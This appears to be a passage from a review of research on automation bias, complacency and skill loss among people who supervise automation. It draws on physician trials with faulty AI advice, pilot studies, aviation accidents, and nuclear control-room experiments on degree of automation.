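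Skitka and Mosier's group also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, whose work has higher stakes than a computer game that students play for course credit. In an experiment with another 144 students, those who shared the monitoring with a partner made as many errors as those who worked alone.

### Whether complacency is an explanation

Sidney Dekker, David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study human error and safety, have objected that "complacency" is a folk label. If an investigator calls a pilot complacent and the only evidence is that the pilot missed a warning, the word restates what happened without explaining it, and no finding could prove it wrong. It also implies that the pilot was lazy or smug, which is convenient for an organisation that does not want to examine how it designed the job.

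This is a fair criticism of how people use the word after accidents, but it applies less well to the experiments. Parasuraman and others who defend the concept reply that it refers to a shift of attention that researchers can measure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency to competition between tasks, and the second experiment in 1993 could have refuted this. If volunteers with nothing else to do had missed just as many failures, competition could not have been the cause. Researchers can also record where people look, as they have done with baggage images, which gives evidence of inattention that does not depend on the misses it is supposed to explain.

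It is harder to show that the shift of attention is a mistake. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that someone with several tasks should look only occasionally at the one a machine handles well. Even a person who divides their time as well as possible will sometimes miss a failure through bad luck. To show complacency, researchers would have to establish how often an ideal monitor would have looked and show that the person looked less often.

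The flight simulations support a weaker conclusion, that bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Volunteers with the variable routine found 82% of its failures while doing the same three tasks, so it was possible to watch more closely. Skitka's students with the aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than the students without it, but did not follow the moving target significantly better. They do not seem to have used any attention they saved by relying on the aid for their main task.

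The dispute therefore matters most for deciding whom to blame. The experiments show that ordinary volunteers miss failures under particular conditions, and someone other than the person watching the screen usually sets those conditions. An investigator could accept all the experimental evidence and still agree with Dekker, Woods and Hollnagel that calling an individual complacent explains very little about an accident.

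### Doctors who receive wrong advice from AI

The simulations used gauges that anyone could learn to read in a few minutes. Medical diagnosis is much harder, and a doctor who follows wrong advice may not have known the right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

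Three other physicians, who did not know which group a participant belonged to, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% on average and the group with altered ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Half of the second group's recommendations were still sound, so scores probably fell further on the altered cases than these averages suggest. The participating physicians did not have to use the recommendations.

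Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information of any kind would harm diagnosis. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken note from a colleague may also be misled, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human source. Qazi and colleagues therefore showed that wrong advice from a model harms diagnosis, but not that the harm occurs because the advice comes from a machine. Their result is enough to worry a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the model's errors, but someone choosing between a model and a human adviser would also want to know whether the source matters.

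The trial also had no group that worked without advice. The comparison group received correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of bad recommendations with the loss of good ones. Some physicians who followed a wrong recommendation might also have reached a wrong diagnosis alone. The physicians had about twelve minutes for each patient and could look things up, so they were not obviously short of time or information, but we can't tell from the difference how many could have caught the errors.

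*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) can answer that question better. The researchers asked 48 participants to listen to 40 recorded heart sounds and classify each as normal or abnormal. They call all of them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. An AI system appeared to recommend an answer for each sound, but the researchers had edited its answers by hand. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

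Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers show how well they did without help, which stayed about the same throughout. The sounds had therefore not become noticeably harder, and tiredness is unlikely to explain what happened next.

As the system got worse, the accuracy of final answers across both halves of the participants fell from 81% in the first block of ten sounds to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards, final answers were less accurate than the unaided first answers. Some participants had therefore classified a sound correctly and then switched to the system's wrong recommendation, even though they had already made the check that a hospital would expect of them. In the last block, 52% of the final answers were correct among participants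 who answered before seeing the recommendation, compared with 65% among those who saw the recommendation first.

Every recommendation in that last block was wrong, so the share of correct answers was also the share of wrong recommendations that participants caught. Overall, they caught 58%. Not all of the misses were failures to use what they knew, because participants sometimes misheard a sound even when unaided and so had no correct answer of their own.

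After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported the decline, although the system had just been wrong ten times in a row. On a five-point scale, average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04. Those who answered before seeing each recommendation became less confident in these first answers, although their unaided accuracy had not declined. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the system.

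Unlike in a clinic, participants in the experiment could not examine the patient or see other test results, and the system deteriorated faster and more completely than real systems usually do. A slower or intermittent decline would be harder to notice. The mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret, but accuracy had fallen below the unaided level before they appeared. Experience made no difference to the results.

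Participants also had a good reason to defer to the system, because the researchers had told them that it was 96% accurate in earlier tests. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and makes errors independently of the system's. The system would be right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of cases, and the reverse would be true in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%, so the doctor should expect the system to be right in six out of seven disagreements. A doctor who reasoned this way about each sound separately would have followed the system throughout, even though it was broken.

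Doctors could, however, have detected the malfunction by counting how often they disagreed with the system. A doctor who is right 80% of the time should disagree on about two heart sounds in ten with a system that is 96% accurate, and on about eight in ten with one that is always wrong. But keeping count mentally while listening to heartbeats is difficult, and a doctor who sees the recommendation first may never form an opinion to compare with it. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers may be better placed than the treating doctor to detect this kind of malfunction, because they can monitor results over many patients.

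## Whether supervisors keep the skill to judge: evidence from aviation

The doctors in the heart-sound experiment worked with a failing system for only 40 recordings, too short a time to lose a skill. Airline pilots supervise automation for years, so their experience is a good test of Bainbridge's prediction that people who supervise a machine gradually lose the ability to do its job. An autopilot steers, an autothrottle sets the engine power, and a flight management computer follows the route, while the crew watch and take over if something fails.

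### Three things a pilot can lose

A pilot who rarely flies by hand may lose *hand skills*, which include scanning the instruments and making the small corrections that keep an aircraft on its path. Pilots use *reasoning skills* to work out the aircraft's position without a map display, remember what comes next, or decide which of two conflicting instruments is wrong. They can also lose situation awareness, such as knowing how fast the speed is dropping or what the autothrottle is doing.

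Pilots' skills fade over months or years, but even a pilot whose skills are intact can lose track of the situation in seconds. The two problems also need different remedies. Flying by hand while following a display that shows which way to steer gives pilots practice in manual control but little in navigation. A clearer display can show pilots what is happening, but it won't restore a skill they have forgotten.

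### What experienced pilots had kept

*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) draws on a 2014 NASA experiment that tested hand and reasoning skills separately. In it, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is the display that shows which way to steer.

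The pilots had nevertheless kept their hand-flying skills fairly well. When they approached the runway without either aid, one strayed badly to the side and two strayed badly above or below the path. These pilots noticed quickly and broke off the landing. Pilots controlled their speed less well in the busy minutes after they abandoned a landing and climbed away.

Navigation without the flight management computer went much less well. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the older radio equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which they should give up a landing, and four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

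Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters. All five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who had checked. The pilots could detect the fault, but many did not follow it up well enough to avoid its effects.

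About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Navigation errors were more common among pilots whose minds wandered more often, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the skill through disuse. This is plausible, but a pilot whose mind wanders during a test may make mistakes for that reason alone. With 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The experiment tested each pilot once, so it shows which skills were weak but not how strong they had been before.

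### Practice and precision

Haslbeck and Hoermann found clearer signs of fading manual flying skills in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline fly a simulated approach to Munich by hand, without a flight director, in gusty wind and low cloud. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

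*Stirring the Pot*, a follow-up by Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), reports that the short-haul pilots had averaged about 16 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with two to four for the long-haul pilots. The long-haul first officers had about twice as many total flying hours as their short-haul counterparts, but this experience did not make up for the lack of recent practice.

However, the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator and the long-haul pilots an A340. Haslbeck and colleagues argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but they accept that the aircraft type could explain part of the difference. A stronger test would move pilots between short-haul and long-haul work and measure them before and after.

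These results are compatible with NASA's, because Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, such as 300 feet from an assigned altitude, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely pilots held the path. A pilot can become less precise and still land safely. But pilots may misjudge how much skill they have lost. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate on all five manoeuvres.

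### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, later reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight-control computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The screen listed several consequences of the failure but not its cause.

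The co-pilot who was flying took control and raised the nose. At 2:10:16 his colleague correctly said that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The colleague noticed that they were climbing and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By about 2:10:36 the left-hand display was showing the correct speed again.

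A stall warning began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose. Neither he nor his colleague mentioned the warning.

When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The computers rejected readings of the wing's angle to the airflow whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning depended on those readings. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, so the right action appeared to cause the stall. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose again. The recording ended at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot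 disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling, and probably never realised that they had lost only their airspeed readings. The co-pilot may have thought they were flying too fast. The flight director, which disappeared and reappeared several times, may have encouraged him to raise the nose. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, and may have kept the pilots from recognising the stall warning.

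The co-pilot at the controls moved them too much, but the main failures were in diagnosing the fault and knowing what the aircraft was doing. It is less clear that either co-pilot had lost a skill, because neither had trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false.

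The NASA experiment included a similar failure that made all the airspeed readings wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and eight did so at least four times. But 14 lowered the nose when they first felt the warning, and all but one eventually diagnosed the problem. The Air France crew might well have diagnosed it too if they'd had a quiet hour to study the same instruments. But they had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly normally, and their training had not prepared them to recognise the problem in that time.

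### Asiana 214

Pilots can also misunderstand automation that is working as designed. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high in clear weather. According to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, the pilot selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. That mode flies towards an altitude the crew has set, and the aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

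The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change. At 500 feet the speed was right, but the engines were still idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the roughly 700 needed to stay on the path. The crew continued the landing, although Asiana's procedures required them to abandon it at this point.

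At about 200 feet the crew realised they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall and three passengers died. According to the NTSB's presentation on the accident, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time. The pilot had asked for the flight director to be off, but the crew never had both off together.

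The crew had time to judge the approach, and the instruments showed what they needed to know, but they did not connect what they saw with what the autothrottle was doing. More practice at flying by hand might have helped the pilot manage the descent, but it would not by itself have taught him when the autothrottle stops protecting the speed. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, poor supervision by the instructor on board, and the complexity of systems that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not explained well enough. The accident is therefore weak evidence that automation had eroded the crew's skill, but good evidence that three people watching can all miss a change of mode.

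### The 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved a different problem. Designers had assumed that pilots could diagnose a fault almost immediately. The software, called MCAS, was meant to act only if a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the air, and it relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people.

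The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. When pilots tested the hazard in a simulator, Boeing reproduced only the nose-down movement. It did not simulate the failed sensor, which in the real flights also set off a vibrating stall warning and alerts about conflicting speeds and altitudes. The tests therefore did not measure how pilots respond when they have to pick out the movement from several simultaneous symptoms, as the crews did.

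ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a failure within one second and react within another three. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* reports that the crew that crashed and the crew that had the same fault on the previous flight both took about eight seconds to respond. According to ThePrint, the earlier crew still needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was happening and stop MCAS, and the crew that crashed never worked it out.

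Boeing had evidence of the difficulty before either crash. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic". CBS News reports that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

Fading skill explains little of this. Before the first crash, pilots who did not know about MCAS lacked information as well as time. After it, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had Boeing describe the symptoms in the flight manual and tell crews to use two switches that cut off the electric controls moving the nose. The Ethiopian crew discussed these switches and apparently used them, but knowing the remedy was not enough when the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to hold the nose up by force. They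 seem to have turned the electric controls back on shortly before the crash.

### The overall safety record

Investigators study crashes in detail, but few people write about the flights on which automation prevented one. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Cockpits became far more automated between those periods, but engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and training also improved, so automation does not account for the whole gain. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

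The Leonidov article counts 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which commercial jets went out of control in flight. In 41 of them, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition of the aircraft's condition or wrong control movements. This count includes both poor hand skills and failures to understand the situation, and it does not show how well the pilots could fly before they flew automated aircraft. Leonidov estimates about 450 million flight hours over the period, or about one of the 41 cases per 11 million hours.

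Automation can reduce the total number of accidents while making pilots worse at handling the few emergencies it leaves to them. Comparing the overall safety of automated and older aircraft will not reveal that loss of skill. Finding the loss would not mean that airlines should remove the automation, because they could keep it and try to preserve the skills crews need when it fails.

### Rules on practice and crew size

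Regulators broadly favour more manual practice. As Leonidov recounts, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in regular training and to encourage it on ordinary flights where possible. The FAA made a similar recommendation in 2017. After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to allow more manual flying in training and normal service.

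Manual flying practice is encouraged, but Leonidov finds that the rules do not specifically require it between yearly proficiency checks, and that those checks often test manual flying only briefly. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article proposing that people who supervise AI should practise without it, says instead that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot". Training in recovering from unusual positions has been mandatory since 2019, which addresses part of what the Air France crew lacked.

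Rules that count landings can also miss the skill in question. The BEA notes that the more experienced Air France co-pilot had flown the outward leg to Rio himself to keep his qualification up to date. That gave him a recent landing, but no practice at flying by hand at 35,000 feet.

Nobody has good evidence on exactly how often pilots should practise. Leonidov models skill after *t* months without practice as *R*(*t*) = *R*(0)*e*^(−*λt*), where *R*(0) is the starting level and *λ* is the rate of forgetting. He wants skill to stay above 80% of its starting level. If reasoning skills fall by 30% in four months, *λ* is about 0.09 a month and a pilot would fall to 80% after about two and a half months. However, Leonidov attributes the 30% figure to the NASA experiment, which did not measure decline over time. The formula shows how the practice interval depends on the rate of forgetting, but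 researchers would have to test the same pilots repeatedly to find that rate.

Pilots should also practice the reasoning that automation normally does for them. An airline could have them navigate without the computer in a simulator, or identify an unexpected fault on their own. In the NASA experiment, pilots whose airlines had given them some training with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

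Regulators have been more cautious about reducing the number of people who can notice a problem. US rules require at least two pilots on scheduled airline flights. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. EASA research published in 2025 concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could show this to be as safe as two pilots at the controls. On Air France 447, the second co-pilot noticed the climb, and a pilot flying alone would have had nobody to point it out. But all three pilots on Asiana 214 missed the same change, so a second person is a useful check only if they keep track of the flight themselves.

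### A test outside the cockpit

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the comparison that the pilot experiments lack. It uses records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the video. After the system arrived, doctors used it for some examinations and worked without it for others. The study compares unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after.

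Researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop. If the AI caused it, a hospital could not assume that its doctors would do as well as before if the system became unavailable.

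But the study was observational, and different patients came in each period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres.

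Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose the ability to recognise a growth. Doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the system's prompts. Researchers could test these two explanations with recorded examinations, by pointing to the part of the picture that contains a missed growth and checking whether the doctor then recognises it.

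## Whether trained crews resist these effects: evidence from nuclear control rooms

Many experiments on complacency used volunteers who had just learned their task. Nuclear operators hold licences, work in crews, follow written procedures and practise emergencies on simulators, so they might be much better at noticing when automation goes wrong. American regulators made on-site simulators compulsory only after an accident in 1979, when a crew misread the state of its reactor for more than two hours.

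### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed.

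An emergency system started automatically and pumped water into the reactor. But the operators had learned to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a specified level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Their reversal of a correct automated decision was a false override.

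The misleading light was an information limit that a sensor on the valve itself would have removed. But the operators disregarded other signs of a leak. The control room displayed the temperature and pressure of the cooling water, but no instrument showed directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. Operators who understood the reactor better might have worked this out. Their emergency procedure didn't include the fact that the leak would continue until they closed a second valve, the block valve, and their training simulator could not reproduce what they were seeing. More than a hundred alarms made the signs harder to pick out. Time was a smaller problem, since the crew had over two hours to find a valve they could have closed quickly.

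A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had already made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was at only 9% power, there were no serious consequences. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. When two crews make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be their training and equipment than carelessness. After Three Mile Island, operators learned to protect the reactor's cooling first, whatever the alarms indicate.

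The accident is evidence that a licensed crew can fail badly, but not that automation made this crew worse. To test that, researchers have to compare people doing the same job with more and less automation.

### The lumberjack effect

In a control room, a computer might highlight a falling pressure, diagnose a leak, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. Each is a higher degree of automation than the one before.

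Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work and reduce the operator's workload, but to worsen performance when the automation fails, because operators have lost situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this is called the lumberjack effect because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They had tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

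For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a higher score, minus the number in which it went with a lower score, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to +1. The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down (nine experiments), −0.29 for situation awareness and −0.24 for workload.

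These averages measure how consistently results moved in one direction, not how large the changes were. A tau of −1 could mean that people took a second longer to respond or that they missed every failure. The result for breakdowns is also less certain than the result for routine work. Only five of the nine experiments pointed clearly in the expected direction, and the reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test for an effect in that direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

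The effect seemed much stronger in experiments comparing automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also chose an action. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of these experiments seem to have measured that performance, which is weak evidence for a rule about where to stop automating. A stronger effect here would matter a great deal for human review, because reviewers usually receive a proposed decision and not just a well-organised file.

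Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that any of this applied to experts. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that these four give the claim little support. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, appears to have tested what happened when the automation failed. It found no significant effect, though the controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an unreliable aid.

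### Licensed crews with a stuck valve

A 2002 experiment at the Halden laboratory in Norway produced better data, using a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. Eight licensed crews each carried out a test procedure under four conditions. The computer did none of the steps for them in one condition and progressively more in the other three.

During the test, one of the plant's relief valves stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island, and the crew was supposed to close the block valve beside it. A further disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, then made the plant depend on the relief system. The reactor then shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. Some crews found the solution quickly, others tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem.

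In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that more automation did not measurably change how well crews handled the fault or how heavy they found the workload. Crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall.

Two related simulator studies also did not find the expected harm. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes an experiment in France in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after a failure. But the participants were mostly engineers and worked alone. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a whole plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when something failed. The researchers searched their records and found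 17 probable cases of operators losing track of what the plant was doing. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study had no condition with less automation, so it does not rule out that the operators would have done better by hand.

### The objections

Wickens and colleagues replied that the Halden experiment was not a proper test, because the plant failed while the automation kept working. The procedure computer never recommended a wrong step or hid the state of a valve. A working computer that helps crews manage faults might well make them better at it.

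This is their best point, but it has a limit. When the valve stuck, the computer could not continue because the plant had not met the conditions for the next step. For the crew, the automation had stopped helping. Jamieson and Skraaning later argued that real automation often fails this way, because something it depends on goes wrong, as in the 737 MAX crashes. Mica Endsley, who developed a standard measure of situation awareness and otherwise sides with Wickens, accepts that the stuck valve was a realistic failure. But when the computer stopped, the crew had a sign that something was wrong. The experiment provides no evidence about how crews would cope without that sign, for example if the computer reported that an open valve was closed.

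Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with experts. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. At Three Mile Island, for example, an operator might have rated the relief valve as very important while wrongly believing that it was closed. Endsley added that operators might already have worked out what had happened by the time they answered.

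Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that operators had to keep in mind throughout, and that the usual method of pausing the simulator to ask questions interrupts the work. They had developed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for eye tracking. These are good reasons to try a new measure, but they do not show that it captures what operators knew at the moment of the fault. The increase in situation awareness is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, because arguably nobody measured the relevant kind of awareness.

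The experiment also did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when automation fails, so the experiment could not show whether crews gained anything in routine work that they might lose in a failure. This omission is less serious than it may seem, because the prediction about failures can be tested separately, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign of the predicted decline.

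Whether the experiment could have detected an effect depends partly on the number of crews. With eight crews each working under two conditions, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average change is slightly larger than one standard deviation of the crews' individual changes. Automation could therefore have made crews noticeably slower without producing a statistically significant result. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the experiment may have had somewhat low statistical power. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which they calculated gave a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and again found none. This makes a large effect unlikely, but the 94% figure depends on the effect size they assumed.

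With more automation, the operators themselves reported more difficulty staying in touch with the procedure and worse cooperation with the computer. Both trends were statistically strong, and Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had given them too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that opinions may reflect unfamiliarity with new equipment or dislike of it, and that experiments would be unnecessary if operators' opinions were enough.

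The operators' opinions deserve some weight, because people who feel out of touch may compensate by working harder, which could hide a problem until a busier day. However, the published statistics for both these ratings and the increase in awareness appear to count operators individually, although members of a crew went through the same events together. If so, the p-values understate the uncertainty in both findings.

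Endsley also argued that crews who had met one stuck valve would have been ready for the next, and that they had no competing tasks to distract them. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that each scenario involved a different valve and a different disturbance, and that the crews had to diagnose several problems at once. They had also randomised the order of the conditions. Some crews still failed to find the block valve in later scenarios, which supports their reply. But randomising the order does not make a fault unexpected, and the experiments on complacency suggest that a single failure after a long period without one is the hardest to notice.

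Endsley also pointed to the many aircraft accidents in which experienced crews lost track of their automation. These accidents prove that even experts can lose track of automation, but not that a higher degree of automation makes such accidents more likely. Establishing that would require knowing how often crews successfully handled similar failures with more and with less automation.

### What would settle it

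A decisive experiment would make the automation itself fail. For example, a procedure computer could show a valve as closed while other instruments showed it open, recreating the misleading indicator light at Three Mile Island. Some licensed crews would use a computer that only displayed the plant's condition, others would use one that also chose or carried out the steps, and a comparison group would work by hand with the same instruments. Researchers would first measure performance on routine work. Shortly before the failure, they would ask operators for the current values of important readings, and then record whether and when each crew noticed the failure.

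Each crew could be given only one such failure, because it would be suspicious afterwards, so the researchers would need many crews. Suppose 90% of crews with the simpler computer noticed the failure and 60% of those with the more automated one did. The researchers would need about 32 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large difference. That is 64 crews in all, without counting the comparison group, whereas Halden had eight. A single laboratory would struggle to recruit so many, but power companies could insert the failure into the simulator training that their operators already attend.

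The experiment should vary one clearly defined system, because it is hard to say how automated a whole plant is. Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their slides how they tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how much automation was active in each. They counted the automatic devices and the steps that operators took over, and measured how long the devices were working. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. A manager told that a "medium" degree of automation is safest would have the same trouble applying the advice.

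The result would matter to regulators because much of the guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to judge control rooms rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. The NRC has been running its own simulator experiments to fill the gap. Watkins and colleagues compared automation that waits for the operator's consent before each action with automation that goes ahead unless the operator objects. This is close to comparing two forms of human review, approval in advance and live monitoring.

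Operators responded faster in some tasks when the automation could proceed by itself, but it did not consistently reduce their workload. In some scenarios they felt more hurried, particularly in the simpler tasks, which is understandable because they had limited time to object. On average they trusted the two kinds of automation about equally. People who already tended to trust automation interacted with it differently, so a plant could get different results from the same design depending on who was on shift. Watkins and colleagues present this as research that may inform the NRC's reviews, not as regulatory guidance.

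### Time margins and automatic protection

Plants can decide which actions to leave to people before this dispute is settled. For a safety-critical action, engineers can compare the *time available*, from the start of the fault until it is too late to prevent the harm, with the *time required* for a crew to notice, diagnose, decide and act. The difference is the *time margin*. Under American guidance on relying on operators' actions, plants are expected to make this comparison and test their estimates with real crews in a simulator.

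Some crews can be too late even when the average time is within the limit. Suppose a crew has 12 minutes to stop a leak, and crews in the simulator take 8 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 2. If their times follow a normal curve, about 2% of crews would be too late. If the average were 10 minutes, about 16% would be too late, even though the average would still be 2 minutes under the limit. A small test is also weak evidence. If all eight trials in a test succeed, the failure rate could still be up to 31%, at the usual 95% confidence.

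Diagnosis is the hardest part to estimate. An engineer who assumed that the Three Mile Island crew would recognise the leak would have estimated a very large time margin, because closing the block valve was easy and the crew had a long time to do it. Boeing made a similar mistaken assumption about 737 MAX pilots. A realistic test therefore has to present the fault with all its confusing symptoms, without telling the crew what to look for.

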